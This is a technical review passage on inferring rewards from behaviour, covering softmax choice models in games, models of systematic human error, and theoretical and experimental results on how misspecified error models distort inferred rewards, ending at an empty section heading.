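Most methods that infer exact payoffs instead of bounds assume softmax play. Much of this work concerns zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table describes both players' payoffs. If the players have m and n actions, the table has m × n entries, but the log-odds of their choices give only m + n − 2 equations. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations for 100 unknowns.

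The players' randomness can also make it impossible to infer the stakes from their choices. In ordinary matching pennies, the loser pays the winner a fixed amount, and in equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, whatever the amount. An observer who knew β could infer the stakes from the error rate of someone choosing alone between winning and losing that amount. In the game's equilibrium, both actions have the same expected payoff, so there are no errors from which to infer the stakes.

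Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, reduce the number of unknowns by making the payoffs depend on a few parameters. Their algorithm starts from initial parameter values. It solves for the softmax equilibrium with β fixed at 1, calculates how a small change in each parameter would shift that equilibrium, and adjusts the parameters to make the observed actions more likely. It then repeats these steps with the new values.

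The method also handles games with several moves. In a simplified poker game with four cards, each player has 256 complete strategies, but the algorithm needs only 16 numbers per player because it describes play one decision at a time. Ling and colleagues used the algorithm to infer how players believed the deck was stacked. In a simulated security game, they inferred the value of each target from the defender's actions alone.

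Their estimates generally improved with more data, but in a version of rock–paper–scissors, going from 2,000 to 5,000 observations improved the predicted strategies without improving the estimated payoffs. All the data came from simulated players who followed the assumed model, so these tests do not show how well the method would work on people. A follow-up, *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019), also estimates the players' rationality.

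In 2019, Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon introduced multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for games with many states. They gave each agent its own discriminator, with a reward network and a shaping network as in the single-agent method. In their equilibrium concept, agents take turns making softmax responses to the actions the others have just taken, whereas in quantal response equilibrium they respond to the others' average behaviour. The agents' actions can therefore be correlated, as when teammates coordinate. Training needs only the probability of each agent's action given the others' actions, which avoids computing the equilibrium for every candidate reward.

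*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows when softmax play in a zero-sum game identifies the payoffs. The paper assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features and that the observer knows β. The weights are then unique exactly when the m + n − 2 equations include d independent ones. Matching pennies does not meet this condition even when the only unknown is the size of the stake, because both equations reduce to 0 = 0.

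When the condition holds, their method estimates each player's action frequencies, takes the log-odds and finds the weights by least squares. The average squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of observations. When the condition fails, the method returns a set of payoffs that contains all the feasible ones with high probability. Liao and colleagues extend the approach to Markov games, which have states and transitions like a Markov decision process but two players. In these games, the log-odds give Q-values, which give the rewards as in the single-agent case.

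If β is unknown, it again trades off against the scale of the payoffs. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed resolve this in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) by fixing the overall size of the weights. They prove that the weights and β are then both identifiable if the equations have enough independent information and the players do not choose uniformly at random. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimates of the weights and of 1/β are off by the same factor, but the relative weights are still correct.

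Both methods assume that the two players are equally noisy. This matters in a zero-sum game because the observer combines evidence from both players about one payoff table. If one player is noisier, their choices imply smaller stakes than the other's do, and the least-squares fit falls between the two. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber could not fit their laboratory data with one β for both players, and that they proposed a separate β for each.

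## Human mistakes that are not random noise

The softmax rule treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. If Ana takes the worse option today, the observer has no reason to expect the same mistake tomorrow, and the probability of a mistake depends only on how much value she would lose by making it. Real mistakes often follow a pattern. People take the same detour every day, give in to the same temptations and overlook the same details when they are busy. These systematic errors recur in the same direction, so they don't average out with more data.

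Researchers have built error models for several such patterns. Most of these models keep the softmax rule as their last step and change either the values that go into it or the options it applies to.

| Pattern | What the model changes | What the softmax applies to |
|---|---|---|
| People treat similar options as one | Gives less weight to options that resemble others | Trajectories, reweighted by similarity |
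| People repeat their mistakes | Supposes that people choose a whole policy | Policies |
| People have false beliefs about the world | Replaces the real transitions with the believed ones | Soft Q-values under those beliefs |
| People give in to immediate rewards | Discounts steeply at first, then more gently | Present-biased values |
| People plan only so far ahead | Stops the search early | Values from the shortened search |
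| People overlook things | Lets β vary between comparisons or features | Rewards weighted by attention |

### Similar options

Nested logit stops near-duplicates from drawing choices away from other options, but only if an analyst can first sort the options into groups. The possible movements of a robot arm form a continuum with no obvious groups. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replaced the groups with a measure of similarity:

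P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward) / total similarity to all the available trajectories

Two trajectories count as similar if their features, such as distance from an obstacle, are similar, and similarity falls along a bell curve as the features grow more different. If three equally good routes are practically identical, each has a total similarity of three, so together they get the probability that a single route would get.

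To test the idea, Bobu and colleagues showed 77 online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could pass it by a route on the left or an equally long route on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two extra routes on the right, also of the same length. The softmax rule predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

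With 37 people, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half, so extra routes may still attract some extra choices. Bobu and colleagues also set the similarities by hand in this test, counting the right-hand routes as three copies of one option. The result supports the idea of grouping similar routes, but it doesn't test their measure of similarity.

An observer also learns different amounts from the same demonstration depending on which of the two models it uses. With the softmax rule, it learns too little from a movement that resembles many other good ones, because the rule gives that movement a low probability under every reward that favours movements of that kind. It learns too much from an unusual movement. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the observer recovered the true reward more reliably when it used the model that had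 generated the data. LESS should therefore improve reward inference to the extent that people choose as it predicts.

The only test of inference with human demonstrations measured consistency, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An observer can't consider every path the arm might have taken, so Bobu and colleagues drew random samples of alternatives and checked how much the inferred reward depended on the sample. LESS was more consistent than the ordinary softmax rule when the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the observer used one person's demonstration with up to 100 alternatives. With 300 or more, the two methods did not differ. When the observer combined all 12 demonstrations, the softmax rule was more consistent.

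### Mistakes that one person repeats

Suppose Ana can walk to the noodle shop by two routes and takes the longer one four days in a row. If the observer already knows her reward, these choices don't change the softmax rule's prediction for the fifth day. But people form habits, so most observers would expect her to take the longer route again.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, captured this by applying the softmax rule to whole policies:

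P(policy) ∝ P₀(policy) × exp(β × expected discounted reward of the policy)

Here P₀ is a base distribution, which describes how common each policy would be if rewards didn't matter. A person draws one policy and sticks with it, so each action the observer sees is evidence about the policy and therefore about later actions.

Suppose that always taking the longer route would reduce Ana's total reward by 3/β, and that the base distribution has the shape Laidlaw and Dragan used in their experiments, which gives more weight to policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state. The observer initially gives the longer route a probability of 12%. They raise this to 59% after seeing her take it once and to 92% after seeing her take it four times, whereas a softmax observer who starts at 12% stays at 12%.

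This also affects what the observer infers about her reward. The softmax observer gives four long walks in a row a probability of about one in 4,300 under her true reward, so it takes them as strong evidence against that reward. Under the policy distribution, the probability is about one in 20, because the second, third and fourth walks mostly repeat the information from the first.

The result depends on the base distribution. If that distribution favoured policies that choose at random, past actions would be little help in predicting future ones. Laidlaw and Dragan chose its shape partly because it made past actions informative.

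The distribution covers infinitely many policies, so they approximated it with a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy. They trained the network to produce policies that earn high rewards but differ from one another. They then trained a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from the actions so far. None of this required human data, but they had to know the reward in advance.

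They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the softmax model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other human players, even though it had to adapt to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

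Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play alongside each of these models, then paired them with a simulated person based on human data. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored consistently higher than those trained with softmax. Giving them a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference. This is surprising, since the model's main advantage is that it can adapt, and it may be because such partners are hard to train.

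Laidlaw and Dragan did not test reward inference. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't be expected to find the right reward when it is unknown, which is a serious warning about using softmax for a game like Overcooked. They also argue that better predictions should lead to better inference. This is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow, because a model can predict habits well without identifying their purpose.

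### False beliefs about how the world works

People can plan well and still act badly if they are wrong about what their actions will do. Suppose Ana thinks the noodle shop is open only half the time. She then values the walk at −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5, less than the 4.5 she expects from the canteen. With β = 2, she goes to the canteen 88% of the time. Now suppose an observer sees only her choices at the desk, knows her other rewards and assumes she knows how often the shop is actually open. The observer will conclude that noodles are worth 6.25 to her instead of 10.

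*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) keeps the maximum causal entropy model but replaces the real transitions in the soft Bellman equation with the transitions the demonstrator expects. The observer first watches the demonstrator perform tasks with known rewards and finds the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable. It then uses those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

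An observer who only watches someone walk towards one known goal cannot rule out that the person believes every possible action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals. They also tried assuming that the person expects each action to have the effect that some available action really has, as if the person had confused the buttons on a controller. Both measures made the estimated beliefs more accurate in simulations, although the second helps only if the person's beliefs are not too far from reality.

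Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. For each button press, the software computed where the player expected the craft to go and took whichever action came closest to producing that result in the real game. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

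This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful for helping people, but Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only in a simulated grid world. In that test, the maximum causal entropy model failed to learn the rewards of agents with false beliefs when it assumed the agents knew the real transitions, but learned them accurately when it used the estimated beliefs.

### Ignorance and present bias

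In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modelled people who may lack information about their options and may be tempted by immediate rewards. Their agents update their beliefs as they learn more, discount the future hyperbolically, and choose by softmax on the resulting values.

With an ordinary discount factor, the passage of time alone never reverses a preference. Under hyperbolic discounting, it can, because a reward v after a delay d is worth v / (1 + kd), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Someone with k = 1 per minute might set out for a café meal worth 10 that is five minutes away, on a route that passes a shop selling doughnuts worth 5 after three minutes. At home, the person prefers the meal, valued at 10/6 = 1.67, to a doughnut, valued at 5/4 = 1.25. At the door of the doughnut shop, the preference reverses,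 because the doughnut is now worth 5 and the meal only 10/3 = 3.33.

The outcome depends on whether the person foresees the temptation. Someone who doesn't, whom economists call naive, sets off for the café and ends up with a doughnut. A sophisticated person knows they would give in and might take a six-minute route that avoids the shop, since 10/7 ≈ 1.43 is still better than 1.25.

An observer who ignores present bias will think that the naive person prefers doughnuts. The observer will also have trouble explaining the sophisticated person's detour without assuming that this person likes the longer street or made a mistake. An observer who allows for present bias can explain both journeys by assuming that both people prefer the café.

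Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate preferences, beliefs and biases together, then compared the model's explanations with those of people who saw the same choices. In both sets of explanations, some of the choices resulted from systematic departures from optimal behaviour. The experiment shows that the model's inferences resemble people's, but it doesn't measure how accurately the model recovers preferences from real choices.

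### Limited planning

In the softmax model, the chance that someone chooses the best action depends on how much better it is than the alternatives, not on how hard it is to find. Two routes through a maze may be equally long and lead to the same prize, but people are more likely to miss the one that is harder to work out.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, suppose that people run a sensible search algorithm but stop it early, after a number of steps called the inference budget. The observer can't see this budget, so the observer estimates how often each person or group uses each budget, along with the reward. This would normally require running the search once for every possible budget. But Jacob and colleagues use algorithms that improve an answer step by step, so a 20-step search also produces the answers for all shorter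 budgets.

They compared the model with alternatives on three tasks. In the colour task, one player describes one of three colours to another, and the models must infer from the description which colour the speaker meant. The budget in this task is the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker does about the other player.

| Prediction | Source of data | Accuracy of alternative | Accuracy with inference budgets |
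|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze | Simulated agents | 20% | 44% |
| Intended colour, players grouped by skill | People | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Intended colour, games grouped by difficulty | People | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next chess move, players grouped by rating | People | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The large gain in the maze came from agents that Jacob and colleagues had simulated with their own model. On human data, the differences were small and sometimes favoured the alternative model. That alternative was a softmax model in the maze and colour tasks, but in chess it was another search model that varied how much each group of players explored unlikely moves. The inferred budgets were still plausible, since chess players appeared to search longer if they had higher ratings, faced stronger opponents or had more time per move. In the maze, by contrast, the softmax model assigned roughly the same β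 to agents that looked 1 step ahead and agents that looked 20 steps ahead.

These results provide little evidence about inferring people's rewards. Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players want to win. In the maze, the observer had to infer how much each exit was worth. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in those inferred values, although the agents' randomness must account for some of them. The maze agents choose by softmax on the values their search has found. The chess model is an exception to the usual pattern because its last step uses a different formula, based on how often the search has examined each move.

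Different errors can also produce the same behaviour. If Ana looked only one step ahead, she would see a reward of −1 for the walk and 0 for going to the canteen. With β = 2, she would choose the canteen 88% of the time, as she would if she thought the shop was open only half the time. Someone who plans perfectly, knows the real opening record and values noodles at 6.25 would choose the canteen just as often.

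### Limited attention

In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes letting β vary with the state. This is a simple way to represent a person who is careful in some situations and careless in others, but it makes carelessness hard to distinguish from low stakes.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies a similar idea to comparisons between two options:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

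Both β and η can vary between comparisons. β reflects how much attention the person gives to the difference, and η is a default leaning, such as a tendency to pick the first or the longer answer. Xing takes this form from Matějka and McKay's theory of rational inattention, but treats it as an approximation rather than an exact consequence of the theory.

People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing argues that the second case is especially worrying for AI developers, because they most need people to catch answers that are subtly wrong or misleading.

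Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C also 60%, and B to C 88%, because the difference between B and C is much easier to see. The majority is right about each pair. But the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and no three scores can match them all, because the first and third imply that A beats C by 2.4, not 0.4. The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and zero for C, which wrongly puts B first.

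Xing looked for such inconsistencies in about 15,000 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The part of the log-odds that no single set of scores could explain made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The excess was statistically significant but tiny. After a rough correction for noise, using one score per model lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where one bit is the information in a coin toss. Inconsistencies can also arise from combining votes from people with different tastes or on prompts about different topics, so they aren't specific evidence of limited attention.

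Xing's second dataset gives more direct evidence that β varies between people. Twenty-five people made almost 32,000 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference was known, and the β that best described each person's choices ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. People also took longer when the bars were nearly equal, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times could therefore help an observer tell a close comparison from one where the person missed something. Xing does not test whether using response times would improve the inferred reward.

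People who demonstrate a task may also attend to some aspects of it and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own β:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is the amount of a feature in the trajectory and θ is how much the person cares about it. If β is close to zero for the distance to the laptop, a person who cares about that distance but neglects it behaves like someone who doesn't care, so we can't tell from the demonstrations how much it matters to them.

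Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from the new ones, it assigns a high β to the feature it named and a low β to the rest. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They were told what mattered in the task, so the researchers knew the correct reward. The researchers scored each learned reward by the quality of the movements it favoured, on a scale from the worst available movement to the best. Naming the neglected feature improved the score by 2.1% of that range. Asking for more demonstrations without explanation lowered it by 1.8%, and showing people what the robot had learned before asking lowered it by 1.6%.

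Most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing what people were paying attention to. Without the separate values of β, the score fell by 1.7% even when the robot had named the feature. When Merker and colleagues used the same weighting for all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer significant.

In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked people for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. The robot discarded what it had inferred about neglected features and chose questions that would fill the gap. In simulations, the learned rewards scored 13% higher after five questions than those from a standard method for choosing questions, and 31% higher in the best case. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way and telling people which feature to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward.

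In the simulations, however, people whose attention was directed to one feature revealed nothing about how to balance it against the others, and when people had neglected only one feature, the learned reward eventually got worse as the robot asked more questions.

### The case for the plain softmax rule

The plain softmax rule needs only a reward function, the transitions and β. Every alternative requires additional assumptions or data. LESS needs the right features for judging similarity, and the policy distribution needs a base distribution. Estimating false beliefs takes several tasks with known rewards, and estimating a planning budget requires a guess about how people search. If these assumptions or data are wrong, they can introduce new errors.

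The plain softmax rule is also easier to compute because it gives a single policy, whereas Laidlaw and Dragan had to train several neural networks to approximate a distribution over policies. They acknowledge that the softmax rule can predict accurately in new environments with little data when people are close to optimal. Earlier researchers used it successfully to help people reach a goal that the machine had to infer only from their actions during a single task.

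The Boltzmann rule can be a fair approximation even when people are biased. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β can partly compensate for some biases, such as short-sightedness. On human data, inference budgets improved predictions of the intended colour by at most a tenth of a percentage point over softmax. A single score per language model fitted the Chatbot Arena votes almost as well as possible. If a bias affects all the options about equally, or if different people err in different directions, much of it may look like noise in the combined data.

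Overcooked is the clearest counterexample, because the softmax rule failed there even though the researchers knew the reward. Each player repeated the same mistakes within one game, and the model could not learn from the first few. A model that adapts to habits is probably worth the extra computation for predicting one person's behaviour over a short period.

There is less evidence about inferring rewards. Most tests with people measured how well a model predicted or assisted them, and most tests of reward recovery used simulated people with exactly the bias in question. The two robot studies on neglected features measured reward recovery with real people, but each had only 12 participants, who were following goals the researchers had given them.

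## How a wrong error model distorts the inferred reward

Suppose Ben chooses between two cafés every day. The near one is worth 1 to him and the far one 1.2. He follows the softmax rule with β = 2, except that he overrates the nearest option by 0.5. He therefore treats the near café as worth 1.5 and goes there 65% of the time. An observer who knows β but not the bias divides the log-odds of Ben's choices by 2 and concludes that the near café is better by 0.3. The far café is really better by 0.2, so the estimate is off by the full bias of 0.5.

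Watching for longer makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. The table shows roughly where the estimate falls 95% of the time.

| Days observed | Estimated advantage of the near café | True advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.35 to 0.95 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 to 0.32 | −0.2 |

Random errors distort the inferred reward less than a consistent bias does. If Ben overrated the near café by 0.5 on half of the days and underrated it by 0.5 on the others, he would go there 42% of the time. The observer would put its advantage at −0.16, which is close to the truth because the opposite errors mostly cancel out. But if Ben always overrates the near café, the observer can't detect this from his choices, because an unbiased softmax agent who liked the café more would choose it just as often.

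### The reward that unlimited data leads to

Skalse and Abate analyse this problem for sequences of decisions. Let f be the error model that the observer assumes and g the way the demonstrator really behaves, so that each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward is R\*, the observer eventually learns the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward R̂ that satisfies

f(R̂) = g(R\*)

If f and g are the same, R̂ is correct up to the ambiguity that remains under any correct model. If they differ, R̂ can be wrong in other ways too. Ben behaves like a softmax agent whose reward for the nearest option is 0.5 too high, so the observer infers that inflated reward.

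Some errors in R̂ are harmless. One standard is that R̂ should have the same optimal policies as R\*, which is enough for a machine that will follow an optimal policy. A stricter standard is that R̂ should rank all policies in the same order as R\*, which matters if the best policy is unavailable and the machine has to choose among worse ones. For the softmax models, Skalse and Abate proved that R̂ meets the chosen standard exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to R\* by that standard.

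### Mistakes that the standard models tolerate

| Assumed error model | R̂ has the right optimal policies if | R̂ ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Softmax on optimal Q-values | The best action is always the most frequent | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | A condition with no simple description holds | Only β is wrong |

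Softmax on optimal Q-values is the most robust error model. The observer infers Q-values from the logarithms of the action frequencies, so the most frequent action in each state gets the highest inferred Q-value. The inferred optimal policies are therefore right as long as the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state (and equally good actions equally often). Ben doesn't meet this condition, but he would if the far café were worth 1.6, because he would then choose it slightly more often than the near one.

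If a demonstrator makes every mistake at the same rate, however bad the mistake is, an observer who assumes Boltzmann errors can still find the best option but misjudge the others. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the demonstrator picks them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time. With β = 1, the observer infers that the first option is better than each of the others by 2.9, and so wrongly believes that the other two are equally good.

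Few demonstrators satisfy the condition for a correct ranking, which is that they follow the softmax rule exactly, with the same β in every state. Their β can differ from the assumed one and can even depend on the reward function, as it would if people took more care over things that mattered more to them overall. Suppose a person makes two decisions a day. In the first, the better option is worth 1 more than the other and the person's β is 2. In the second, the difference is 1.5 but β is only 1. An observer who assumes β = 2 throughout infers differences of 1 and 0.75. A machine that could get only one of the two decisions right would then choose the first, even though the second matters more.

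An observer who mistakes one kind of softmax agent for another can infer the wrong best action, even if the demonstrator takes the best action most often. Suppose a direct route is worth 1, while another road forks into two routes worth 1.2 each. A demonstrator who applies softmax to optimal Q-values with β = 1 takes the forking road 55% of the time. But an observer who assumes maximum causal entropy expects having two routes to add ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to that road's value. Since the demonstrator only slightly favours the road, the observer concludes that the direct route is worth 0.49 more than either of the other two.

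The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, because the observer treats every action the demonstrator takes as optimal and every other action as inferior. The observer infers the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes all the optimal actions and no others, in which case the model is correct.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

These results show only whether a reward is right or wrong, not how wrong it is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did not determine what happens when the observer's discount factor or transitions are only slightly wrong, but suggested that the inferred optimal policies would "presumably" be similar to the true ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied the question using a measure of the distance between two reward functions.

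The ordinary distance between two reward functions, treated as lists of numbers, does not measure how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it far from the original but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A reward function whose values are all close to zero is also close to its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

The distance that Skalse and Abate use, called STARC, first removes the differences that don't affect the ranking:

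1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, select the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length (the square root of that sum), which removes the scale. A trivial reward has length zero and stays at zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the results.

For a choice that repeats in a single state, step 1 amounts to subtracting the average reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and step 2 turns these into 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The table shows how far various inferred rewards are from this result.

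| Inferred values (true values 2, 1, 0) | Distance |
|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. Skalse and Abate overstate the difference when they describe such rewards as nearly perpendicular, or almost unrelated, since their formula puts perpendicular rewards 0.71 apart. But 0.5 is still a serious error, because in the table it is enough to get the best option wrong.

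If the distance between the inferred and true rewards is small, switching to a policy that scores higher under the inferred reward can lower the expected true reward only slightly, compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some switch that looks like an improvement would cause a substantial loss on the same scale. In a given environment, any other distance with both properties agrees with this one to within constant factors.

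### Slightly wrong discount factors and transitions

Skalse and Abate used this distance to show that the earlier guess was wrong. If the observer's discount factor or transitions differ at all from the demonstrator's, none of the three standard error models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only exceptions for the discount factor are environments where actions don't affect the next state.

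Potential shaping cancels at only one discount factor, which causes the same problem here as when a reward is moved to a new environment. Suppose the demonstrator discounts at 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Rewards that differ by shaping at 0.9 produce the same demonstrations, but no single inferred reward can be close to all of them at 0.89. Many rewards also fit the demonstrations equally well at 0.89, and some are far from the true reward at 0.9.

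The same reasoning applies to the transitions, with redistribution in place of shaping. Ana gets −1 for every walk to the noodle shop. Someone else might get +1,000 when the shop turns out to be open and −4,005 when it is shut. If the shop is open 80% of the time, this also averages −1, so the two people behave identically. If it is open 79% of the time, the second person averages about −51 and should stay away.

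A more realistic error model would not necessarily help, because the proofs cover every model whose predictions stay the same under shaping or redistribution, including almost any model with ordinary discounting. An observer also cannot expect to know γ exactly, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

But the example also shows how extreme a reward must be for an error of one percentage point to matter this much. For ordinary rewards, the effect can be small. Suppose Ana's true γ is 0.9 and noodles are worth 10 to her. An observer who knows all her other rewards infers the value of noodles from her choices at the desk. Assuming γ = 0.89, the observer infers 10.04, and assuming γ = 0.8, 10.5. The theorems rule out only a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so a guarantee could still hold for a restricted set of rewards.

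### Slightly different behaviour

Skalse and Abate also asked what happens if the demonstrator's policy is always close but not identical to what the model predicts. A small difference in behaviour is harmless only if rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different policies. They proved that no continuous error model has this property, so neither softmax model has it.

The proof relies on rewards that are nearly trivial. With β = 1, someone who values one option at 0.01 and another at 0 picks the first 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. These rewards are as far apart as possible, but a bias of half a percentage point would make one person look like the other. Even without bias, an observer would need about 160,000 choices to reliably tell either person from someone who is indifferent.

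Skalse and Abate grant that such rewards are unlikely to reflect people's real preferences or to be inferred by an algorithm. They add that requiring every reward to have a certain overall size doesn't solve the problem. A person is almost indifferent between options worth 1,000.01 and 1,000, even though both values are large. Requiring a minimum size for what remains of the reward after shaping is removed would exclude these cases.

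A similar problem could still arise when preferences are very strong. With β = 1, a person who values three options at 20, 10 and 0 picks the first 99.995% of the time, and so does a person who values them at 20, 0 and 10. An observer can easily identify each person's favorite, but a tiny bias could reverse the inferred order of the other two options.

These failures are less alarming when measured by what people lose. Someone who really is almost indifferent loses only 0.01 if their preference is inferred backwards. The loss can be larger for a demonstrator who cares a great deal but chooses very carelessly, because their choices are also nearly even.

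### Assumptions that keep the error in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a few parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the record most probable. They measure the model's error by its divergence from the demonstrator, which is the average, over the demonstrator's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's true probability and its probability under the model at the true reward. In Ben's case this divergence is 0.12.

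Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case. A demonstrator sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and θ represents whether they prefer low settings (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). This demonstrator's θ is close to 0, and they behave almost exactly as the softmax model predicts, except in a tiny interval at the top of the dial, where each setting is a billion times likelier than predicted. If the record consists of one setting from that interval, the observer concludes that θ is close to 1. Narrowing the interval can make the divergence between the model and the demonstrator's actual behavior as small as we like. Hong and colleagues proved that someone who knows the record can construct such a demonstrator for any model and any environment with continuous actions.

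They rightly regard this case as contrived. The interval is so narrow that the demonstrator would almost never choose a setting inside it, so the record is a fluke. More observations of the demonstrator would correct this mistake, but no amount of data would correct the observer's mistake about Ben.

Their positive result needs two assumptions. Only one value of θ may fit the data best under the correct model. And the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere, under both the real behaviour and the model. Then

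average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The bound that Hong and colleagues call linear limits the squared error in proportion to the divergence, so the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error itself.

If Ben's observer considers only differences between −1 and 1, c is about 0.18 and the bound allows an error of up to 1.2, while the actual error is 0.5. If Ben overrated the near café by only 0.05, the bound would be 0.08. So a better model gives a tighter bound, but for a given model, more data doesn't tighten it.

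Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when a demonstrator has false beliefs about the transitions or discounts too steeply. The bound is proportional to the error in the transitions or in γ, but it becomes very loose for far-sighted agents. For example, with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the transitions gives a bound of 800. A divergence that large would mean that the model gives the demonstrator's typical actions practically no chance, so we learn almost nothing from the bound.

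This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a tiny error in γ can ruin the inferred reward, because its assumptions exclude the rewards on which their proofs rely. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing any action's probability. If θ can express shaping, the curve is completely flat in that direction, so c is zero and there is no bound. Skalse and Abate object that the best-fitting reward is rarely unique in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear how often their curvature assumption holds.

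It can fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is worth either θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best action when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as θ grows, so very different values of θ can explain the same choice.

### Tests with simulated and human pilots

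Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in three small grid worlds. A demonstrator could go past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearby one worth 1, and the observer inferred the value of the distant goal. Some demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted too steeply. The error in the inferred value was small whenever the observer's model diverged little from the demonstrator's actual behavior.

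The result was similar in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the position of the landing pad from how a simulated pilot flew. The pilots either misjudged the power of their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly.

In a test with human data, ten people played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled flying could easily infer the wrong location for the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all ten people's flights and treated it as the true human behaviour. They gave the observer error models that mixed this policy with near-optimal flying in different proportions. The observer located the pad more accurately as the share of human behaviour in the model increased.

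This is encouraging, but each improved model in the test moved straight towards the correct one. Better psychological models may fix one bias while leaving another in place or making it worse, and the test does not show that such partial improvements help. The observer also had to infer only one number.

### Biases that help and biases that harm

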